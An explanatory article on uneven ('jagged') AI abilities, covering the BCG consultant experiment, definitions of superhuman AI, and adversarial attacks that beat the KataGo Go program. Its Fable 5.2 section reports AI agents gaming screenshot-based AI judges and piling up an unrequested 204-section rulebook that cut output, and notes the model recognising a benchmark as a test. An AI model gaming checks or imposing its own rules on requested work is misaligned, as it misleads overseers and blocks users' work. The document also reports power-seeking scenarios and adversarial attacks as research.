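# Jagged AI capabilities and what it would mean to call a system superhuman overall

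## What "jagged" and "superhuman" mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems do some things better than almost any person and fail at others that most people find easy. Researchers call this uneven pattern "jagged". The best-known examples are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In the summer of 2025, as The Indian Express reported, systems from Google and OpenAI answered five of the six questions at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's top secondary-school students. Similar models still make mistakes on elementary school problems.

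The meaning of "superhuman" is clear enough for a machine that does one task. A pocket calculator, for example, adds faster and more reliably than anyone alive. The word is harder to apply to a language model, which does thousands of tasks. Whether the model is superhuman overall depends on which people we compare it with and how we count its failures.

### Where the phrases come from

The observation that AI abilities are uneven is older than today's language models. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it is "comparatively easy to make computers exhibit adult level performance on intelligence tests" or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. Moravec explained this pattern, now known as Moravec's paradox, by evolution. Natural selection refined sight and movement over an immense time, so people do both without effort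 and assume they are simple. Abstract thought is, on Moravec's estimate, less than 100,000 years old, and it feels hard because people are not yet good at it. On this account, an engineer who has to build both from nothing should expect abstract thought to be easier. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that the paradox predicts which abilities are harder to build, and reads it as a statement about which problems AI researchers have found worth working on.

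Dell'Acqua, Rajendran and colleagues introduced the word "jagged" in September 2023 in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, which reported an experiment with management consultants and proposed that AI has a "jagged technological frontier". AI easily does tasks inside the frontier, but other tasks that seem about as difficult lie outside it. The journal version, published in March 2026, illustrates this with a dashed line representing tasks that look equally hard to a professional. The frontier cuts across the line, so two tasks on the line can fall on opposite sides of the frontier. AI assistance improves the professional's work on tasks inside the frontier and makes it worse on tasks outside.

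Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, proposed the term "jagged intelligence" ten months later, on 25 July 2024. He used it for the "strange, unintuitive" fact that the best language models could solve complex mathematics problems yet struggle with "some very dumb problems", such as whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Three minutes later Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the 2023 paper, replied that the paper had already called this the "jagged frontier". Karpathy answered that he might have come across it. O'Toole (2026), who reproduces the exchange in *Phrase*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, concludes that the earlier phrase probably inspired the later one. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it beyond Karpathy's answer.

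The jagged frontier of 2023 concerns whether AI makes the people who work with it better or worse at their tasks, while Karpathy's phrase concerns the model on its own. Both go further than Moravec's paradox, which offers the rule of thumb that AI will have more trouble with perception and movement than with reasoning. That rule can't distinguish comparing two decimals from solving an olympiad problem, because both are mathematics. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of the problem, emphasizes that the unevenness is local. A system has pockets of high competence and holes of high error, and a small change in phrasing or formatting can move a question from one to the other.

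### Jagged compared with whom

In his 2024 posts, Karpathy wrote that some things work extremely well and others fail catastrophically, with the important qualifier that this was "by human standards". He contrasted this with the human brain, in which many kinds of knowledge and problem-solving improve together from birth to adulthood. By the end of 2025 he had softened the contrast. *2025 LLM Year in Review* (Karpathy, 2025) reprinted a cartoon of two spiky outlines, one for people and one for AI, which he liked for showing that human intelligence is "also jagged in its own different way".

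The two remarks are compatible. Human abilities can rise together as a child grows up and still leave an adult far better at recognising faces than at multiplying eight-digit numbers. This unevenness doesn't seem odd to people because they share it. Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) build their definition on this point in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, where they call jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept". No single person is equally good at everything, so they compare a model with a whole group of people, while accepting that the group's abilities will also be uneven. A model counts as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses match the group's. A jagged profile is one that differs sharply from the human pattern, so people would themselves count as jagged if the standard were a calculator.

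A jagged profile is a practical problem for a human standard because experience with people is no longer a guide to what the system can do. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell observes that skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things in people, but not in current AI. Exams rely on this link. A bar exam tests a small part of a lawyer's work, and the result is meaningful because a candidate who passes can usually do much of the rest. Interpreting the result this way also involves an unstated assumption that the candidate has not memorised large parts of the internet. A language model can pass without meeting either condition. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from the abilities that current models lack, such as monitoring their own work. Without the processes that underlie human performance, intuitions about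 how a system's behaviour will carry over from one task to the next are "dramatically off the mark".

Whether a system counts as superhuman also depends on the human baseline, which is the human performance it is compared with. Morris and colleagues give two examples. On the visual puzzles of a test called ARC-AGI-1, they give a score of 75% for Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model of late 2025, against a human average of 64.2%. The model beats the average person, but it is well behind someone who solves nine puzzles in ten, so it would not be superhuman by that baseline. The second example is AIME, a mathematics exam of fifteen questions. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 against a human average of 6.24, which puts it in roughly the top 3%. But the people who sit AIME are strong secondary-school students who qualified through an earlier contest, and Morris and colleagues treat them as experts.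 Ordinary adults would have done far worse, so the model's lead would have looked far larger. The comparison also sets a model without tools against people without tools, though in practice both would have search engines and calculators.

### What the classic definitions demand

Two older definitions of a mind above the human level still shape the discussion, and neither allows much jaggedness. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition uses the best human as the baseline and permits no exceptions, so a machine that beat every mathematician and every general but misjudged a simple practical question would not qualify.

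Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The word "all" in his definition matters to this argument only because it guarantees that machine design is included. A system that was superhuman at designing AI and poor at much else might therefore set off the same process, provided that none of its weak abilities were necessary for the work.

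In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence slightly more loosely, as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". "Virtually" allows a few gaps, and "of interest" excludes domains that nobody cares about. The definition doesn't specify whether the gaps can be in important domains. A system that surpassed people in 99 domains out of 100 would seem to qualify, even if the exception was noticing when someone is deceiving it.

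### Five readings of "superhuman"

When people call a current AI system superhuman, they usually mean something weaker than either definition, or something different in kind. Most of these claims can be read in one of five ways.

| Reading | What the system must do | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman at a task | Do better at one specified task | The best humans at that task |
| Superhuman on average | Score higher on a weighted average over many tasks | Whichever baseline the average uses |
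| Superhuman everywhere | Do better at every task in the set | The best humans at each task |
| Superhuman in the worst case | Never fail where a person would succeed, even when an opponent looks for failures | A competent human |
| Superhuman in effect | Reach outcomes against human opposition that people could not reach, whatever the profile | Any human group |

These readings can't be ranked from weakest to strongest. A system that is superhuman everywhere is also superhuman on average, whatever the weights. But it may still fail in the worst case, because a score on a task is itself an average over many attempts. A game program could win 95 games in 100 against the best players and lose the other five to a trick that a decent amateur would see through. The worst-case reading only compares the system with a competent person, so a system could satisfy it without being better than that person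 at anything. It would be superhuman because it never fell below that level, as competent people do when they get tired or fall for tricks.

"Everywhere" also depends on which tasks are in the set. If the set contains the separate steps of a long project but not the whole project, a system could beat the best humans at every listed task and still do worse on the project. *Cognitive Dark Matter* points out that people can watch their own progress and recover from errors before these pile up, even where a machine is better at each step.

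Unlike the others, the last reading concerns results in the world rather than scores. It is harder to meet in one respect, because it compares the system with companies, armies and governments, which pool the strengths of many people. It is easier in another, because the system does not have to be good at everything and might reach its goal without needing the skills it seriously lacks.

### A worked example

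Suppose a system scores +3, +3, +3 and −2 on four tasks, where zero is the best human score on each. This example makes the generous assumption that a point means the same amount of skill on every task.

With equal weights, the average is (3 + 3 + 3 − 2) / 4 = 1.75. This aggregate score, a single number computed from results on many tasks, places the system well above the best humans. The system is superhuman on average and at three of the four tasks, but not at all of them, because its capability floor, the level it reaches on its weakest relevant ability, is −2.

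If the fourth task carries a share *w* of the total weight and the other three split the rest equally, the average becomes 3(1 − *w*) − 2*w*, or 3 − 5*w*. This is zero when *w* is 0.6 and negative when *w* is larger, so with more than 60% of the weight on the fourth task, the same scores no longer make the system superhuman on average.

Anyone who draws up a list of tasks sets weights by deciding how finely to divide each ability, so one of the four tasks could end up with sixty per cent of the weight or more. Splitting the fourth task into five smaller ones, each with a score of −2, gives a plain average of −0.125 over the eight tasks. Splitting each of the three strong tasks in two instead gives an average of about 2.29 over seven tasks. There is no single natural list to use: Morris and colleagues mention psychological theories with ten to twenty broad abilities, an American government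 database of 232 work activities and a European one of some 14,000 skills.

The result also depends on the baseline. If the best human is four points above the average adult on each task, the system scores +7, +7, +7 and +2 against the average adult, so it no longer falls below the baseline on any task.

The four scores cannot settle two of the five readings. The −2 does not show that the system fails in the worst case, because a system somewhat below the best human may still be above a merely competent one. Each +3 may hide a few absurd failures, so the +3s do not show that the system is safe in the worst case either. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* makes the related point that a model can be very good on average and still hard to use productively if its user cannot tell where the errors are.

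Whether the system is superhuman in effect depends on how the tasks fit together. If they are four steps of one plan that fails when any step fails, the fourth is a weak link, meaning a step whose failure limits the whole result no matter how skilled the system is at the other three. If the system can hand the fourth task to a hired person or ordinary software, the −2 may hardly matter.

### Decisive strategic advantage

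The largest claims about superhuman AI concern power. The extreme case of being superhuman in effect is what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder achieve "complete world domination". *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, adds that whether a lead is large enough depends on the holder's situation. A technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. A list of abilities therefore can't establish that a system has such an advantage, because the advantage also depends on the strength of the opposition.

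A high average would be good evidence if the system's opponents set it tasks at random. But opponents who know about the −2 on the fourth task will try to make the contest depend on that task, which makes the worst-case reading more relevant, especially if domination requires safety from future attacks as well as present ones, as the EA Forum entry suggests it may. However, a system that chooses when and where to compete may be able to avoid the fourth task, and a large enough lead at one task, such as designing better AI, might let it remove the weakness.

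Destruction may require much less capability than domination. A system with a single strong ability might be able to wreck much of human civilisation and be destroyed in the attempt, without ever having held a decisive strategic advantage.

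## The consultants' experiment that named the jagged frontier

The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from a 2023 experiment at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a large management consulting firm. BCG and researchers from Harvard, Wharton and other business schools tested how GPT-4, then the most capable language model available, changed the work of highly trained professionals. GPT-4 made the consultants clearly better at one set of tasks and worse at another task that was equally part of their normal work.

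### How the experiment worked

Dell'Acqua and colleagues report results for 758 consultants, about 7% of BCG's consultants below management level. The researchers randomly assigned 385 of them to a set of product-development tasks that GPT-4 could do well, and the other 373 to a business case that it tended to get wrong. Within each group, they randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus some videos and documents on how to prompt it. Everyone first did a similar task without AI so the researchers could measure their skill. The consultants had reason to try hard, because BCG offered a form of recognition that counted towards their annual bonuses and withheld it from the bottom 5%.

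The 18 tasks inside the frontier followed the launch of a new shoe from the first idea to the marketing. They included proposing ten ideas for an underserved sport, dividing the footwear market into segments, drafting a press release and writing an inspirational memo to staff. Three MBA students scored each answer from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used AI.

The task outside the frontier was harder to build, because the researchers needed one that consultants would do well and GPT-4 would get wrong. They started from business cases BCG uses in job interviews. The consultants had to advise the head of a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet of figures and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete by itself, but a few details in the notes changed what the figures meant. Someone who read both carefully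 could find the right brand. GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion even when given the instructions, figures and interviews together. The researchers tested and revised the tasks several times until each set was on the intended side of the frontier.

Little about this case would have warned a consultant that AI would do poorly on it. It resembled their daily work and used the same kinds of documents as the practice case about sales channels they had just done. It wasn't especially hard for people either, since 84.5% of the consultants without AI got it right. The researchers designed the two sets of tasks to be comparably complex, but no consultant did both, so none could compare them.

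### What GPT-4 changed

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside: average quality (1–10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Inside: share of tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Inside: minutes to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Outside: correct answers | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Outside: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Outside: coherence of the advice (1–10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

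Inside the frontier, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster, according to both the 2023 working paper by Dell'Acqua and colleagues and the 2026 journal version. For quality, the working paper gave a gain of more than 40%, but the journal version gives 29.9% for consultants with GPT-4 alone and 33.9% for those who also had training, or 32% on average. In *Centaurs and Cyborgs*, his 2023 account of the experiment, Mollick had warned that the working paper was not yet peer reviewed and might contain errors.

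The size of the gain also depends on who grades the answers. When GPT-4 graded them, the gains were only 17.1% and 19%, partly because it gave the consultants without AI much higher marks than the MBA students did. Design students who rated the creativity of each shoe idea separately found gains of 11.7% and 14%, but when design students graded the answers to all 18 tasks, the gains were about 36% and 39%. GPT-4 clearly helped, but "about 40%" is at the top of the range.

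Less skilled consultants seemed to gain the most. In the working paper, those who had scored below average on the first task improved by 43% with AI, and those above average by 17%. Some of this difference would probably have appeared without AI, because people who do unusually badly on one task tend to do better on the next.

Outside the frontier, 84.5% of consultants without AI found the right brand, and those with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to do so. The journal's abstract calls this "19% less likely", but the relative fall is about 23%. Training did not help. The trained group finished fastest and had the fewest correct answers, although the difference in accuracy between the two AI groups could be due to chance.

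Graders who did not know the right answer also rated the recommendations for coherence and persuasiveness. Consultants with GPT-4 scored higher, including those who chose the wrong brand. The estimates imply that wrong advice written with GPT-4 scored roughly 7 out of 10, while correct advice written without it scored about 6. A manager who judged the recommendations by how well they were argued would often have preferred the wrong answer.

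### People with GPT-4, not GPT-4 against people

The experiment compared consultants with and without GPT-4 but had no group of answers from GPT-4 alone. It therefore can't show that GPT-4 was superhuman at any of the 18 tasks, even though quality rose by about a third. A consultant can do better with an assistant than alone even if the assistant is the weaker of the two. In the researchers' tests, GPT-4 got the brand case wrong, yet most of the consultants who had it still found the right brand, so many of them must have ignored it, corrected it or used it only for the writing.

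The experiment also did not measure how much of a consultant's work was outside the frontier. Dell'Acqua and colleagues chose the tasks because GPT-4 did well or badly on them, and only one was outside, which they acknowledge as a limitation. That one task is enough to show that experienced professionals can be misled on familiar work, but not how often this happens. Their preregistered plan did not mention a jagged frontier, so the concept is an interpretation of the results rather than a prediction that they confirmed.

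The researchers also measured success differently in the two cases. The shoe tasks had no single right answer, so graders scored the quality of the responses, while the brand case had a right answer. Consultants with GPT-4 also did better on coherence in the brand case, the measure there that most resembles those quality scores. If the shoe launch had contained a hidden mistake, the benefit of AI might have looked smaller. The experiment may partly have found a gap between work that reads well and work that is correct.

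In a single project, the choice of brand would be the weakest step, and an excellent press release and market analysis are worth little if they promote the wrong brand.

### Gaps that the user cannot see

GPT-4's mistake would not have hurt the consultants if they had known when to ignore the model. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans works out how much users lose by not knowing this.

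Gans places all possible tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The correct answer changes randomly along the line, so neighbouring tasks have similar answers and distant ones may have very different answers. The AI knows the correct answer at scattered points. For a task between two of these points, its best estimate is on a straight line from one known answer to the other. If the known points are at *a* and *b*, the expected squared error at a task *x* between them is

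(*x* − *a*)(*b* − *x*) / (*b* − *a*).

This is zero at either end of the gap and largest in the middle, where it equals a quarter of the gap's length. Its average over the gap is a sixth of the length. Because the known points are scattered at random, some gaps are much longer than others, and the system makes much larger errors in the long ones.

The main result is that users run into long gaps more often than they would expect from the average gap. Gans illustrates this with a bridge whose spans alternate between two metres and eight metres. The average span is five metres, but someone who walks across spends 80% of the distance on the eight-metre spans, so the average weighted by distance walked is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If they can only tolerate an average of six, they would wrongly conclude from the plain average of five that the bridge is safe. Statisticians call this the inspection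 paradox. It is stronger when the known points are scattered at random, because a random task then falls in a gap that is, on average, twice as long as the average gap.

Whether to use the AI also depends on the stakes. Gans sets the value of using it at 1 − error/*q* and the value of doing without it at zero, where *q* is large when mistakes do little harm or are easy to catch. Suppose the average gap is one unit long. The gap containing the user's task is then two units long on average, and the expected error is a sixth of that, or 1/3. If *q* is 1/4, using the AI for everything is worth 1 − 4/3 = −1/3 per task, so a user who can't see the gaps is better off not using it.

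Suppose the same user can see how large the error is likely to be on each task. In a gap shorter than one unit, the expected error is never more than 1/4, so using the AI there is never worse than doing without it. About 26% of tasks fall in such gaps, and tasks near the ends of longer gaps are safe too. By using the AI only for these tasks, the user gains from a system that was not worth using blindly.

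A better system is still uneven. If it knows twice as many points, the spans of the bridge shrink to one and four metres, but the walker still covers 80% of the distance on the longer ones. The average span underfoot falls to 3.4 metres, which is fine for someone who can tolerate six but too long for someone who can tolerate only three, even though the plain average is now 2.5.

The argument about averages has a weakness. The plain average misleads because it counts every gap once, regardless of length. If an evaluator drew test questions in the same proportions as users' real tasks, the average would be right and the paradox would disappear. Users would still benefit from seeing the gaps, because even a correct average does not show which tasks they should keep for themselves.

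The model also assumes that people avoid a system when they expect using it to leave them worse off. But many of BCG's consultants relied on GPT-4 where it misled them, perhaps because its wrong answers were so well argued. Gans expects people to learn where a system is reliable, but slowly when tasks differ in many ways at once. This is consistent with the BCG experiment, where teaching consultants how to prompt GPT-4 did not make them better at catching its mistake.

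### Where the frontier lay in November 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, a far more capable model than GPT-4, on 9 November 2026. Mollick, who had used it before the release, called it "Jagged AGI". For this purpose, he defined AGI (artificial general intelligence) as an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer. According to 新智元's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), a Chinese press report on his tests, he judged that Fable 5.2 "almost" met that definition. His definition compares AI with most experts rather than the best ones and leaves out physical work and dealing with people, so it is weaker than any of the classic definitions of a superhuman mind.

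Mollick had already applied the phrase to OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 in April 2025, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes. He considered both models superhuman in some areas and unreliable in others. By November 2026, he thought the remaining gaps were in taste, judgment and knowing when to stop or cut, and were no longer mainly simple errors.

Some of Mollick's results were impressive. Given a single instruction, Fable 5.2 turned a small USB keypad into a games console with six working games, although he knew of no published guide for doing this. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, said its business plan would have impressed him if a team of MBA students had submitted it at the end of term. On a first reading, he found its research paper on entrepreneurship better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But the paper was 182 pages long, because the model responded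 to every criticism from its AI reviewers by adding another analysis and never deleted anything.

Mollick saw the same habit on a larger scale when he asked Fable 5.2 for a collection of three-dimensional worlds drawn entirely by code. The model directed teams of agents, copies of itself that each worked on part of the job, and they built 328 worlds in two days. The quality varied, and three teams had separately made a cyclone of animals, one with reindeer, one with manta rays and one with storks. Mollick told the system to stop building new worlds and polish the ones it had.

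According to 新智元, the agents turned "polish" into a test. A new version of a world had to beat the old one in a blind vote by AI judges, who looked at 12 fixed screenshots. The teams soon learned to improve whatever was in those screenshots. The lead agent banned this and wrote stricter rules, and by the next morning there was a rulebook of 84 sections that Mollick had never asked for. The agents added a rule for every new problem and never removed an old one. After 12 days the rulebook had 204 sections and 87,500 words, approving a new world took about a day, and output had fallen from hundreds of worlds a day to around ten.

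Mollick then had Fable 5.2 set up a separate team of consultants to review the process from outside. Output recovered to more than 30 worlds a day, with most of the quality checks still in place. This makes it hard to say which ability was missing. The system could improve the process once someone told it to, but its own critics and judges only looked for faults to fix. They didn't check whether all the checking still served its purpose, so Mollick had to notice the problem himself. He accepts some of the blame because his instruction was vague. He also remarks that many people would fail a test of general intelligence if creating a bureaucracy disqualified them.

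A failure like this is harder to detect than the one in the BCG experiment, where the brand case had a right answer that a grader could check. Nobody can mark a rulebook right or wrong, and each new rule probably seemed reasonable when the agents added it.

Mollick's tests are one expert's informal trial and much weaker evidence than the BCG experiment he helped run. He chose the tasks, judged the results himself and had no comparison group of people doing the same work. Downes (*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, 2026) found the demonstration convincing but could not afford to test the model himself, so he relied on Mollick's honesty. Another informal trial, of the older Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, had a similar result. *A quick update on using Claude Fable 5 for research* describes a paper that had real citations and decent reasoning but relied too much on secondary sources and was of doubtful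 originality.

Benchmarks are more systematic, though they test the model on its own rather than people working with it. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by thezvi, collects benchmark results that are also uneven. Fable 5.2 made a large gain on the Remote Labor Index, a test based on freelance projects, but scored only 7.2% on a benchmark of legal work, up from 6.4%. Claude Opus 5.5, a cheaper Anthropic model, still did better than Fable 5.2 on two tests in which a judge rates finished work. This fits Mollick's impression that taste and judgment are improving more slowly, but two tests are limited evidence.

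Fable 5.2 also did poorly on Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a year, even though its business plan had impressed a professor of entrepreneurship. Andon Labs, the company behind the test, reported that the model placed small orders without bulk discounts, negotiated badly and treated customer complaints and failing suppliers as possible traps. However, Fable 5.2 had information about Vending-Bench and correctly identified the simulation as a test, so it might behave differently with real customers.

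## Superhuman Go programs that people can beat

GPT-4's uneven results on the consultants' tasks aren't very surprising, because the tasks were varied. Playing the board game Go is a single narrow skill, and the best programs have been better at it than any person for years. Even so, researchers found a way to beat the strongest public Go program almost every time, and one of them learned to do it without a computer's help during the game.

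In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. When the opponent fills the last empty point next to a group, the whole group comes off the board.

### Why KataGo counts as superhuman

KataGo is an open-source Go program that David Wu published in 2019. It learned by playing tens of millions of games against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning from any position. The program searches possible continuations, using the network to evaluate them. Go programmers measure this search in "visits", roughly the number of positions examined before each move, and more visits make the program stronger.

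*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) estimates KataGo's strength through a chain of comparisons. An earlier program, ELF OpenGo, had won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. The best network in the first KataGo paper was slightly stronger than ELF OpenGo, and later KataGo networks were stronger still. The paper rates the 2022 network, searching with 512 visits per move, at about 4,500 on the Elo scale, which is based on game results. The top-ranked human had a rating of 3,845, so the program should win about 98 games in 100 against that player. Without any search, the same network played like a weak professional, and it passed the best humans at around 128 visits per move.

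The chain is less exact than these numbers make it look. ELF OpenGo's 20 wins in 20 games show only that its true win rate was probably above 83%, and every later step assumes a program that beats a strong opponent would also beat everyone that opponent beats.

More direct evidence came in July 2026, when Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, met KataGo in Seoul, ten years after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1. Shin had a two-stone handicap, a head start that computer analysis valued at 18.5 points and a 99% chance of winning. He lost the first game and won the next two, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」* (2026) reports that before the match he had put his chance of beating KataGo at about 10%. He had also said that beating AI in an even game was "currently impossible", according to International Business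 Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*.

Some analysts had thought that top players might need as many as six stones, so the gap between them and KataGo may be smaller than those analysts believed. Three games are too few to be sure, and Shin said he was not confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. But the best human player needed a large head start to win, which is good evidence that KataGo is superhuman at ordinary Go.

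### An opponent trained on a frozen copy

Wang and colleagues trained a program, which they called an adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo.

KataGo trains by playing against itself, so both players improve together. In this experiment, KataGo never changed, and the adversary learned only from its own turns. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could feed any position into that network and read the output, but they did not use its internal weights.

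The adversary started with a random network, so it would have lost every game against KataGo at full strength and learned slowly. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it first against early, weak versions of KataGo, moving it to a stronger version each time it won often enough. Once it could beat the newest network without search, they gradually increased KataGo's search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

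The researchers first trained an adversary that exploited how a game of Go ends, which is when both players pass. The adversary claimed one corner and left scattered stones across the rest of the board. Human players would treat those stones as dead, but under the computer rules KataGo used, the stones stopped the surrounding territory from counting. KataGo passed when its estimated chance of winning was above 99.5%. The adversary then passed too and won on points.

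An attack that got KataGo to pass too early won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. But 32 visits of search were enough to stop it, and a sceptic could call it a technicality about scoring. Wang and colleagues blocked the attack completely with a rule that kept KataGo from passing too early, then repeated the procedure against the patched program.

The new adversary exploited a weakness in how KataGo plays. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo without the patch at 4,096 visits per move, a setting well above human strength. It won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 at ten million. With so few games, the true win rate at ten million visits could be anywhere from below 60% to above 80%. At that setting, KataGo takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

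Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, or days of work by one graphics processor of a standard type. Training KataGo took at least 15,881, so the adversary needed less than 14% as much. A version of the adversary with about half as much training won 94% of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

More search clearly helps KataGo, but it takes a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits, each from the last point at which it could still have won. Given a billion visits, KataGo still chose a losing move in all five.

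### The ring

The adversary plays badly from the start, and in a typical game KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passes 90% within ten moves. The adversary then places a small, seemingly doomed group of stones in one quarter of the board. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones eventually join into a ring, which Wang and colleagues call a cyclic group.

Over the next hundred moves or so, the adversary builds a second wall around the outside of the ring. This traps the ring between the wall and the small group inside it, with fewer and fewer empty points next to it. KataGo could still save the ring with a simple move. The Go expert on the team judged that even someone who had played for a few months might find such a move. KataGo plays elsewhere and loses the ring, which is so large that its capture decides the game. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above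 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

The closed shape itself seems to cause the network's errors. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed only in the colour of one stone, which determined whether the ring was closed. The change barely affected the real state of the game, but many versions of KataGo gave the two positions very different evaluations.

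Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the method by studying the adversary's games, then played without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was the strongest program available on KGS, a popular Go server. He also won after giving the program head starts of three, five and nine stones. A human professional given nine stones would almost certainly beat any opponent. Shin, by contrast, needed a two-stone head start. Reports of his wins describe careful territorial play and a well-known opening sequence, so he seems to have won by playing Go well.

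The adversary can't play Go well. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. Wang and colleagues put it on the KGS Go server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games against the public and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

### Why no rating can express this

Elo ratings turn the difference between two players into a prediction. If one player is *D* points ahead, the expected share of wins is

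1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

Under the Elo formula, a player who wins a share *p* of the games should be rated 400 × log₁₀(*p*/(1 − *p*)) points above the opponent. For a 97% win rate, the gap is about 604 points. KataGo had a rating of about 4,500 with 512 visits and was stronger with 4,096, so the adversary should be rated above 5,100. Beginners beat the adversary, even though that rating would make it by far the best Go player in history.

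Suppose we instead give the adversary a beginner's rating. GNU Go, an old program stronger than 17 kyu, is about 2,100 points below a version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, that played at roughly the level of the best humans. KataGo at 4,096 visits is stronger still, so the gap between the adversary and KataGo would be even larger. With a gap of just 2,100 points, the Elo formula predicts that the weaker player will win about one game in 178,000, but the adversary won 973 in 1,000.

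Skill is non-transitive among these players, as in rock-paper-scissors. Professionals beat beginners, KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and beginners beat the adversary. Each winner needs a higher rating than the loser, so no set of ratings can fit all four results. Rating the adversary between beginners and KataGo would get both of its results wrong.

Researchers had some reason to expect this would not happen with a program as good as KataGo. An idealised form of self-play provably ends in a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Czarnecki and colleagues had also argued in 2020 that games like Go become more transitive as players improve, so circles would occur mostly among weak players. Wang and colleagues found a circle that includes a program far better than the best humans.

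Ratings also hide the weakness because they depend on which opponents a player faces. Suppose KataGo wins 99% of its games against ordinary opponents and 3% against those who know how to build the ring. If one opponent in a thousand knows how, KataGo still wins 98.9% of its games, and its rating hardly changes. If every opponent knows how, the same program wins only 3%.

Exploitability is a better measure of the worst case. It is how much the best possible counter-strategy gains compared with perfect play on both sides. If the players take black and white equally often, perfect play gives each of them half the wins. An opponent that wins 97.3% of its games therefore shows that KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits is at least 47.3 percentage points out of a possible 50. A better counter-strategy may exist, so the true value could be higher, but nobody can calculate it for a game as large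 as Go.

Whether KataGo is superhuman at Go depends on what the task includes. It should win a tournament against professionals playing normally, but it would probably lose a long match against Pelrine. It does not meet the worst-case standard, because it loses from positions that a competent human would easily save.

### Three defences

After the attack became public, one clear way to fix KataGo was to train it on the positions it misjudged. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each defended program.

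KataGo's developers introduced the first defence. Since December 2022, they have started a small share of its training games from positions that contain a ring, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent. The defended program never lost to the original adversary.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round they trained KataGo against the latest adversary until its results stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. They mixed ordinary self-play into KataGo's training to preserve its skill at normal Go.

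The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo and similar programs used convolutional networks, which analyse the board by combining information from small neighbouring patches. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method of judging groups that fails on large ones. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that with 32,768 visits it plays at the level of top humans.

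| Defence | New attack | Visits per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set positions, December 2023 network | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| Set positions, December 2023 network | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Set positions, May 2024 network | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, by the adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, by a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
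| Nine rounds | Ring, by the same separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

All three defences failed to remove the weakness, some more badly than others, but they did make KataGo harder to beat. The separate adversary in the nine-round experiment took less than 5% of the defender's compute to train, but it was nearly useless once KataGo searched 4,096 positions. The ring attack on the December 2023 network also weakened with more search. Its win rate fell from 65% to 27% at 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI. By contrast, the original adversary had still won 72% of games at ten million visits.

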